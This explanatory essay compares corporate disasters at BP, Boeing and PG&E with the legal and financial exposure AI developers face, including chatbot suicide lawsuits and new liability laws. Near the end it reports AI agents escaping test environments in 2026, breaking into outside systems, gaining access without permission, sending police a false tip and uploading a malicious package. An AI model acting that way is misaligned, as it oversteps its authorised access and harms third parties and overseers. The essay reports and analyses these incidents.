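BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The tower normally held 6.5 feet of liquid. This time it held 158 feet, but a faulty gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. The liquid overflowed into a drum with an open chimney, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the top. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal agency that investigates such accidents. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

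Maintenance spending at BP's Texas refinery had already fallen by 41% in the 1990s when BP ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. The refinery then cut the number of control-room operators in the area from two to one, and in 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. Knutson (2010), in *Blast at BP Texas Refinery in '05 Foreshadowed Gulf Disaster*, lists smaller savings, including just over $1 million from cutting inspectors and maintenance workers and $50,000 from buying fewer safety shoes.

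In 2002, engineers designing a flare to burn off escaping gas from a neighbouring unit asked whether its pipe should be wide enough to serve the older unit as well. A narrower pipe would save $150,000, and a manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The safety board concluded that a flare would have prevented the explosion or made it much less severe. It blamed cost-cutting for the refinery's decline, but BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

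BP had several warnings. In 2002 the new site director found the equipment "in complete decline". Auditors later found overdue repairs and poor training, and in 2004 three workers died in accidents. A business plan issued eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that costs determined half of the staff bonus at BP's refinery and safety a tenth. The only safety measure was the injury rate, which excluded deaths and was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. In 2004 that rate was the lowest in the refinery's history, according to the trade magazine ISHN, and bonuses went up despite the three deaths. In 2003 BP had stopped basing bonuses partly on the share of known process hazards that managers dealt with on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Consultants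 who surveyed the workforce reported that managers found it more acceptable to save on maintenance because the consequences might come "later, on someone else's watch".

The explosion caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). OSHA, the workplace safety agency, fined BP $21 million, and BP agreed to a $50 million plea bargain with federal prosecutors. In 2009 OSHA fined BP another $87 million for failing to fix many of the hazards behind the explosion. By mid-2010, four more workers had died in accidents at the refinery.

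Other companies learned more from the disaster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes new industry standards that keep flimsy trailers away from dangerous units, limit working hours and track warning signs of major accidents. The board has closed all but one of its 26 recommendations. It still wants OSHA to make companies review how budget cuts and reorganisations would affect safety.

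### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day of work.

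BP's well was about six weeks behind schedule and cost roughly $1 million a day to drill. A presidential commission examined nine decisions that made a blowout more likely, and seven of them saved time, according to Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was “Avoidable”* (2011). In one case, BP sent home a team that had come to test the cement seal, which would have cost about $128,000. The commission didn't say whether the companies had knowingly traded safety for time. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's finding that officials acted "without full appreciation of the associated risks".

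The head of the industry's trade association called the disaster an exception and pointed out that companies had drilled over 42,000 wells in the Gulf, according to KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame for BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011). That record could easily have misled a manager, because most of those wells were in shallow water and this one had already given trouble. In March, oil and gas had forced their way into it, and the crew had to abandon part of the hole and drill around it. If one well in 42,000 causes a $65 billion disaster, roughly what this one cost BP, the average cost is about $1.5 million per well, or a day and a half of drilling. A manager who relied on that average would have concluded that a two-day precaution wasn't worth the delay.

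BP also had some legal protection. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the operator of an offshore well pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill, but capped its liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap doesn't apply if the operator was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. BP waived the cap under political pressure, and would probably have lost its protection anyway, since a judge ruled in 2014 that the company had been grossly negligent. The cap therefore explains little about BP's conduct, unless its managers had counted on it. It matters more for ordinary carelessness. The cap still exists, and the government had raised it to about $168 million by 2023.

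BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012 and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. In 2015 it settled federal, state and local claims for about $20 billion, much of it payable over more than 15 years. By 2018 it estimated its total cost at about $65 billion. Taxpayers bore part of this, because BP could deduct many of the payments from its taxable income. In 2016 BP estimated the cost at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax.

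### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and the original version relied on a single sensor. Boeing wanted airlines to move pilots from older 737s to the new one without expensive simulator training. Investigators for a congressional committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

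Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading had triggered the MCAS software. The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the software in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had deliberately misled the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about those changes.

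Boeing's earlier safety penalties had been small. In 2015 it paid the FAA $12 million to settle several investigations and promised to improve its compliance. It missed some of its targets, which cost it another $5.4 million in 2021.

By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the 737 MAX after two crashes to cost it $18.6 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for fraud, including about $1.8 billion in compensation for airlines. The criminal fine was $244 million, little more than 1% of the cost of the grounding. The largest part of Boeing's punishment therefore depended on regulators' power to ground the aircraft. It is hard to know how much Boeing would have lost if airlines had been free to keep flying it.

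On January 5, 2024, two days before the 2021 agreement was due to end, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and hadn't put them back.

The criminal case then went as follows:

1. In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.
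2. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 the judge rejected the deal.
3. In May 2025, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge. Boeing would "pay or invest" another $1.1 billion, some of it in its own safety and quality programmes, and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). An independent monitor would not oversee it.
4. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Insurance Journal (2026) reports.
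5. An appeals court rejected the victims' families' challenge in March 2026, and refused in May to hear the case again, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

Boeing therefore avoided a conviction but still had to pay damages. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to one passenger's family, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The same award for every victim would total $10 billion, though Boeing settled most of the families' claims privately.

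Boeing's leaders lost much less than the company did. The chief executive at the time of the crashes left with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares. Shareholders who sued the directors over the crashes won a $237.5 million settlement for the company, but the directors' insurers paid it. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a similar suit over the failures behind the door-plug blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

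After the blowout, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month and didn't raise the limit until October 2025. Boeing couldn't sell more aircraft until the regulator was satisfied, which gave it a direct reason to fix its factory. Boeing also bought back the supplier that built the fuselages.

### PG&E

PG&E had a long record of neglecting maintenance. After a 1994 wildfire, a jury convicted it of 739 counts of criminal negligence for failing to trim trees near its power lines.

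On September 9, 2010, one of PG&E's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. Federal investigators traced the explosion to a defective weld from 1956. PG&E's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless, so the company hadn't looked for bad welds. Consultants working for the state regulator found that PG&E had spent about $39 million less on operating and maintaining its gas pipelines than it had collected from customers for that purpose.

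This points to a weakness in how states regulate utilities. The regulator estimates what maintenance will cost and sets prices to cover it. A utility that spends less can often keep the difference, at least until the regulator next sets prices.

In 2015 the regulator imposed $1.6 billion in penalties on PG&E for San Bruno, including $850 million that shareholders had to spend on pipeline safety. The next year a federal jury convicted PG&E of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. The judge fined it $3 million, the most the law allowed for those convictions.

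PG&E also faced something close to strict liability for wildfires. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, a California utility must pay for property damage if its equipment starts a fire, however careful it was. The doctrine originally applied to governments that damaged private property for the public's benefit. Courts extended it to private utilities partly because they assumed a utility could spread the cost among its customers.

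But the state regulator lets a utility charge customers for fires only if the utility acted prudently. In 2017, for example, it refused to let San Diego's utility charge customers $379 million for fires a decade earlier. This resembles a negligence rule, since customers pay for fires that a careful utility starts and shareholders pay for the rest. In September 2018, however, California passed a law that could limit how much shareholders would pay for the previous year's fires, even if the utility had been careless.

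Seven weeks later, a worn metal hook about a century old broke on a PG&E transmission tower. This started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. State investigators found no record that anyone had climbed the tower to inspect it since at least 2001.

PG&E was worth about $25 billion on the stock market before the Camp Fire, and it soon estimated that it might owe $30 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It settled the claims for $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, for a victims' trust. By 2024 the trust was paying victims about 70% of what it had agreed they were owed. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, or $42,000 per death.

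In 2019 California set up a $21 billion fund to pay for later fires, funded half by utilities' shareholders and half by a charge on customers' bills. A utility that carelessly starts a fire has to repay the fund, but the law normally limits the repayments over three years to a fifth of the shareholders' investment in its power lines. If this limit is $4 billion and the fire costs $20 billion, the utility pays a fifth of the cost. If the owner of the chemical plant expected to pay only $200 million, a fifth of the harm from an explosion, it would take no care at all.

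The legislature partly made up for this by adding checks before a fire. To qualify for the limit, a utility needs a safety certificate from the state, which reviews its fire-prevention plan. The limit doesn't apply if the utility consciously disregarded safety. In 2025, after a fire near Los Angeles threatened to use up the fund, the state arranged for another $18 billion, again split between shareholders and customers.

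PG&E has since started shutting off power in dangerous winds and has adjusted its equipment to cut the current within a tenth of a second if a branch touches a wire. By its own figures, the adjustment reduced fires started by the affected lines by about two-thirds. But its equipment started another enormous fire in 2021. When PG&E's probation for the San Bruno crimes ended in January 2022, the federal judge who had supervised it called the company "a continuing menace to California".

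### Did anyone do the sum?

For each of four decisions, the table shows the smallest reduction in the chance of disaster that would have made the precaution worth its cost to the company. The Boeing figure assumes an order of 200 aircraft.

| Decision | Amount saved | Cost of the disaster to the company | Smallest reduction in risk that would justify the expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP: narrower flare pipe at Texas City | $150,000 | $1.5 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
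| BP: no cement test at Macondo | $128,000 | $65 billion | 1 in 500,000 |
| Boeing: no simulator training | $200 million | $18.6 billion | 1 in 93 |
| PG&E: less pipeline maintenance | $39 million | $1.6 billion | 1 in 41 |

The choice BP's managers faced was harder than it looks in hindsight, when the two precautions seem well worth their price, even with the extra cost of connecting the older unit to the flare. A refinery has many parts that could be improved for $150,000 each, and a thousand such improvements would have cost about a sixth of what Texas City earned in 2004. The managers also didn't know how large the bill for an accident would be.

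Still, the drum was an obvious candidate for replacement. It had released flammable vapour at least eight times before, and the company's own safety standard called for replacing it. The manager's "99.999 percent" referred to spending money before regulations required it, not to the chance of an explosion. The safety board found that BP's executives had cut spending without assessing the effect on safety.

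BP did know how to make such a calculation. In a 2000 report it valued a human life at $10 million, which Amoco had refused to do. US agencies also put a value on lives, and theirs were generally lower at the time. At $10 million each, the 15 deaths alone would have justified spending $150,000 on a precaution that reduced the risk by one in a thousand. BP would probably have been safer if it had used the figure more often.

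BP therefore seems never to have calculated the risk at Texas City. The evidence for this kind of failure is weaker for Macondo, where the commission wouldn't judge the companies' motives, and for Boeing, where prosecutors focused on what employees told the regulator. PG&E couldn't have calculated the risk from the San Bruno weld correctly, because it didn't know the weld was there.

The two kinds of company need different remedies. A larger or earlier penalty might have persuaded DuPont to build its incinerator. Such a penalty would do less at a company where nobody compares the savings with the risk, unless the board responded by making someone do so.

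A third possibility is that managers correctly judge what is best for themselves, even when it is bad for the company. Suppose a refinery manager expects to stay for three years. Cutting maintenance would save the company $5 million a year and add $100,000 a year to the manager's bonus, but raise the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion explosion by one percentage point. That extra risk would cost the company an average of $15 million a year, more than it saves. Over three years, the manager would gain $300,000 and add about three percentage points to the chance of being in charge when the refinery explodes. Even if an explosion would cost the manager $2 million in lost earnings, the expected loss is only $60,000. Doubling the company's penalty would not change the manager's bonus or expected loss.

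This fits Texas City better than the other cases, because the safety board documented both the bonuses and the consequences of changing them. Even there, it is only a partial explanation. The site's manager repeatedly warned BP's head office in London about the site's condition and argued against the cuts for 2005, but got back less than half of the money. Senior executives also received misleading reports. One summary sent to BP's chief executive praised progress on safety in 2004 and left out the three deaths at Texas City that year.

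PG&E's ability to pass on costs is a more likely explanation for its failure. Customers had already paid for some of the maintenance it skipped, and it had some reason to hope that they would help pay for its fires. The limit on repayments to the wildfire fund came after the Camp Fire, so it can't explain that fire, but it could make PG&E less careful in future.

### What were the inspectors doing?

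None of these companies was free of inspection, so their disasters count against the way governments inspected them as well as against liability.

OSHA made only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City in the 20 years before the explosion. Ten workers died there in that time, and the agency collected $77,860 in fines, about 45 minutes of the refinery's 2004 profit. In 1992 it cited the refinery because relief valves on another unit released flammable vapour in an unsafe place. It withdrew the citation two years later after Amoco said the hazard didn't exist or had been corrected, and never went back to check.

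Across the United States, a plant in the most hazardous industries would get one planned process-safety inspection every 500 years on average. At that rate, if a company saved $1 million a year by breaking the rules, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make complying less expensive. The $87 million fine OSHA issued in 2009, its largest up to then, was far below that.

The other inspectors had different weaknesses. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, also collected the government's oil revenue, which gave it a reason to keep companies drilling. Some of its inspectors had accepted meals and sports tickets from the industry. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving Boeing's aircraft. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency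 let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. In California, emails released after San Bruno showed PG&E executives privately lobbying the regulator's leaders, including over which judge would hear one of the company's cases.

Better inspection might have prevented some of these disasters. A safety board investigator said the Texas City explosion probably wouldn't have happened if BP had fully followed the existing federal standard. When the board reported in 2007, British authorities inspected each comparable plant every five years, and one Californian county did so every three. But under the British system, BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents in 2000, including a large fire.

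BP also inspected itself. Its auditors and consultants found many of the faults that led to the Texas City explosion, but they had no power to close the unit or restore its budget. More inspections might have changed little if the inspectors could only write reports. Boeing had much less choice about fixing its problems when regulators grounded the 737 MAX and limited its production.

After Deepwater Horizon, the government split the Minerals Management Service so that the officials who enforced safety no longer collected revenue. Congress tightened the rules on how the FAA delegates work to manufacturers, and OSHA began a special programme of refinery inspections. These reforms came after the disasters, so regulators, like the firms, needed an expensive failure before they changed.

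### The companies that didn't fail

These three companies are famous because they failed. They are a biased sample, because nobody investigates a refinery that replaced its drum in time. Even if expensive lawsuits had prevented nine out of ten disasters, a list of disasters would include only the tenth, and lawsuits would look useless.

ProPublica's *BP Accidents Past and Present* reports that federal data showed 518 workplace safety violations at BP over two decades, compared with 240 at Chevron and even fewer at BP's other competitors. BP also had more spills in the Gulf of Mexico than Shell between 2000 and 2009, although Shell produced more oil there. These are raw counts, and some of the gap may reflect BP's older refineries or closer attention from inspectors. But they suggest that companies facing the same laws can respond very differently to the threat of liability.

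Exxon may have learned from an expensive failure. After its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon paid billions of dollars and introduced much stricter safety procedures throughout the company. In 2006 it stopped drilling Blackbeard, a deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, because it feared a blowout, although it had already spent nearly $200 million. Another company later drilled the same well deeper without a blowout. Exxon may have been too cautious, or the second company may have been lucky.

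## What do AI developers pay when their systems cause harm?

AI executives have few figures to show what harm caused by their systems might cost them, whereas BP's managers could have looked up the cost of earlier refinery explosions. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a developer liable for a death linked to a chatbot, and the terms of the best-known settlement are secret. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, was for downloading pirated copies rather than for anything its models did.

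### Deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The ruling didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

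No jury will decide that now unless the case reopens. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The newspaper Dawn quotes the filing's description of a "mediated settlement in principle" and reports that the parties didn't disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Other developers learned that such a case is worth settling, but they don't know how much a settlement costs.

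The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI could have detected and stopped his conversations about self-harm, and that it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use. No court has ruled on either account.

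*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a larger proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still litigating whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

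Proving that ChatGPT caused a suicide will be difficult because so many people use it. The families' lawyers put its weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly 9,500 of those people would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A death soon after a conversation is therefore weak evidence by itself.

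But these families have a record of what happened, which victims of food poisoning rarely have. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone or failed to send them to a doctor. A jury would still have to judge what the person would have done otherwise.

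Some of the suits concern violence against other people. In April 2026 a federal judge let claims against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a related state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling settled only whether the two cases could run at the same time. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that argument, developers will rarely pay when a user attacks a stranger. Since developers also lose few customers over such attacks, they would have little financial reason to prevent them.

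### Did the lawsuits make chatbots safer?

Both companies changed their products after families sued.

| Date | Pressure on the company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new protections for minors the same week |
| Early August 2025 | Press reports of users with delusions | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break |
| Late August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes a post on users in distress the same day, and introduces parental controls about a month later |
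| September and October 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about chatbots and children; California regulates companion chatbots | Character.AI announces that it will stop under-18s from having open-ended chats |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with the states over children's safety on social media | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

Given the timing, the Raines' lawsuit probably made OpenAI act sooner. That doesn't show that the threat of damages was the reason, because the suit also put Adam's death in the news around the world. The publicity could lead parents to stop paying for ChatGPT and legislators to ban it for children, whatever a jury decided two years later. OpenAI had introduced break reminders three weeks before the suit, so it was already working on some of these problems. When Character.AI announced its limits on minors, it cited news reports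 and questions from regulators, although it was also defending itself against lawsuits from several families.

OpenAI introduced parental controls even though they might help the Raines in court. Since 1974, California's courts have let plaintiffs in strict product liability cases use a later improvement as evidence that the original design was defective. OpenAI evidently thought it would be worse off if it did nothing.

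Internal documents could show what worried OpenAI's managers, as they did for DuPont, and the families' lawyers may obtain some. Researchers could also compare companies that families have sued with those they haven't. But all of a company's rivals take a lawsuit against it as a warning, so this comparison would miss part of the lawsuits' effect.

It is harder still to know whether the changes saved anyone. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It said that its newer model gave far fewer bad answers in such conversations, but this measures the model's answers, not what happened to the people. A teenager can also open an account that no parent knows about. The company could learn more by first giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing how often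 the two groups returned in distress.

### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and much of their wording, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and British Columbia had sued in September.

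The states mainly allege that OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. As examples of harm, they say it encouraged suicide and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing safety tests and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

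These suits avoid some of the difficulty the families face. A state that sues over a misleading claim has to prove that the claim was misleading, but usually not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The penalties can also add up. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the maximum would be $1 billion if a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, though it might count far fewer.

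However, a penalty for misleading claims may not make products safer, because a developer can avoid it by saying less about safety instead of making its product as safe as it claimed.

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the inquiry on September 30, amid concern about security incidents that the companies hadn't previously disclosed. On October 14 the agency sent both companies demands for documents, and each demand was more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make top executives testify. The FTC hasn't gone to court to accuse either company of breaking the law.

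The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The 2011 order required an outside firm to assess Facebook's privacy controls every two years for 20 years, so an investigation after the fact led to inspection. The inspection wasn't very good, since in 2017 the assessor found the controls effective even though Facebook had learned during the period under review that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

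### How large could the fines be?

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier AI developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act in August 2026. The table compares the highest fines with annual revenue of $20 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed that level.

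| Law | What triggers the fine | Maximum | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act | Failing to make required reports, or making false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.015% |
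| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the rules for such models, giving the Commission wrong information, or refusing it access to a model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($600 million) |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Using AI in a prohibited way, such as harmful manipulation or exploiting children's vulnerability | 7% of worldwide revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | 7% ($1.4 billion) |

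A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in about 26 minutes. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so relative to its value, that fine would have cost Anthropic about as much as $1 costs a household worth $380,000. Both companies have probably grown since then, which would make the American fines even smaller by comparison. The European fines grow with revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so a 3% fine would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue.

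Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a week of testing before it releases a model that will bring in $2 billion a year. Skipping the test would bring forward about $38 million in revenue. SB 53's fine wouldn't deter the developer even if California were certain to find out. The EU's $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of paying the full amount were above about 6%.

California could fine a developer for more than one violation, and a developer that broke its own published rules would give any later victim strong evidence of negligence. The state laws also have more effect than their fines alone would if a company cares about obeying the law or fears bad publicity. But someone has to detect the violation. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable power to inspect, so the attorney general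 would have to rely on published documents, employees who speak up, or an ordinary investigation.

General consumer law may cost developers more than laws written for AI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts Meta's settlement over children's safety at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* mentions only $942 million won from Meta with the same legal approach. The figures may cover different cases, but even the smaller one is more than 900 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

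### New rules on who can sue

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from December 9, 2026. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product strictly liable for the harm it does, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Suppose a new chatbot persuades a man in Lyon to stop taking his medicine and he ends up in hospital. He has to show three things:

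1. The chatbot was defective, which means less safe than people are entitled to expect.
2. He suffered a kind of harm that the directive covers. This includes injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.
3. The defect caused the harm.

Under EU law, if an injured person's claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The law sets no limit on total damages.

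In most countries, a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the company knew, so a developer can't strengthen it by refusing to test. That removes one reason to avoid testing, though a test report could still help victims prove their case.

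The directive has gaps that matter for AI. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company that loses money because an AI agent deletes its files gets nothing. Someone who loses savings by following an AI's bad financial advice gets nothing either. Models put on the market before December 9 stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counts as a product.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these cases. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims that someone had been careless. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume in some cases that a company's carelessness had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company harmed by an AI system must therefore usually rely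 on its contract or on ordinary national law.

The United States has no federal equivalent of either directive, but two relevant California laws took effect in January 2026. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and lets people injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. AB 316 stops a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including that the harm was foreseeable where the law requires it.

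### Models that entered outside computers

In 2026 several developers' models broke into real computer systems during tests. Most public information about these break-ins comes from the developers, reporters and a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed on November 12. The nonprofits base their allegations in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* partly on press reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is the company's own account of four break-ins.

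| Target | Developer | What reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online platform, apparently the AI model library Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hundreds of agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked the site | OpenAI admits an incident; the nonprofits allege the details |
| A digital library at the University of New Mexico | OpenAI | An agent tried to break in | Nonprofits' complaint, citing The New York Times |
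| An Australian government health database | OpenAI | An agent gained access without permission | Nonprofits' complaint, citing the BBC |
| Philadelphia's police | Anthropic | A model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder | Nonprofits' complaint, citing ABC News, which quoted officials |
| Georgia's vote count data | Anthropic | A model got around a paywall | Nonprofits' complaint, citing Reuters |
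| A public software repository | Anthropic | A model uploaded a malicious package | Anthropic's own account |

Anthropic said its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. It judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express (September 2026) and CNN (August 2026).

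Unlike an explosion, these incidents weren't obvious even to the companies responsible. The nonprofits allege that OpenAI discovered the July break-in only days later, and that developers then began investigating dozens, then hundreds, and finally thousands of possible cases. A small organisation might never notice that an AI agent had looked through its files, or might blame an ordinary hacker. Its chance of compensation would then depend on the developer searching its own records and admitting what it found.

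No payment to any affected organisation appears to have become public. Some may have lost very little, since a university that repels an intruder mostly loses staff time. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000, but it covers only intentional access. Courts haven't settled whose intention counts when a model acts against its developer's wishes. They also often refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

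Suppose a developer's agents enter 1,000 systems and cost each owner $50,000, or $50 million in total. The developer could have prevented this by spending $30 million to isolate its test computers properly. If one victim in ten identifies the developer and wins, the developer pays $5 million, which is $25 million less than prevention would have cost.

Even full compensation covers only the harm that happened, while people worry most about what could happen next time. A model that uploads a malicious package today may do little damage, but a more capable one with the same fault might do a great deal. Similarly, an airline pays no damages when two of its aircraft nearly collide, although the near miss is a good reason to ground the crew and find out what went wrong.

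Reporting rules can make up for some of this, but SB 53 is of limited help. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed, so most of these break-ins would not qualify on that ground. A developer could still be fined for breaking its own safety framework. In October 2026, according to Curi, the Trump administration's new AI task force announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the cause, in response to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

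The incidents have hurt developers in other ways. They helped prompt the FTC's investigation, and the states cite them against OpenAI. In both cases the pressure came after the facts were public, so a developer that discovers another break-in has some reason to regret having looked for it.

### A lawsuit to stop development

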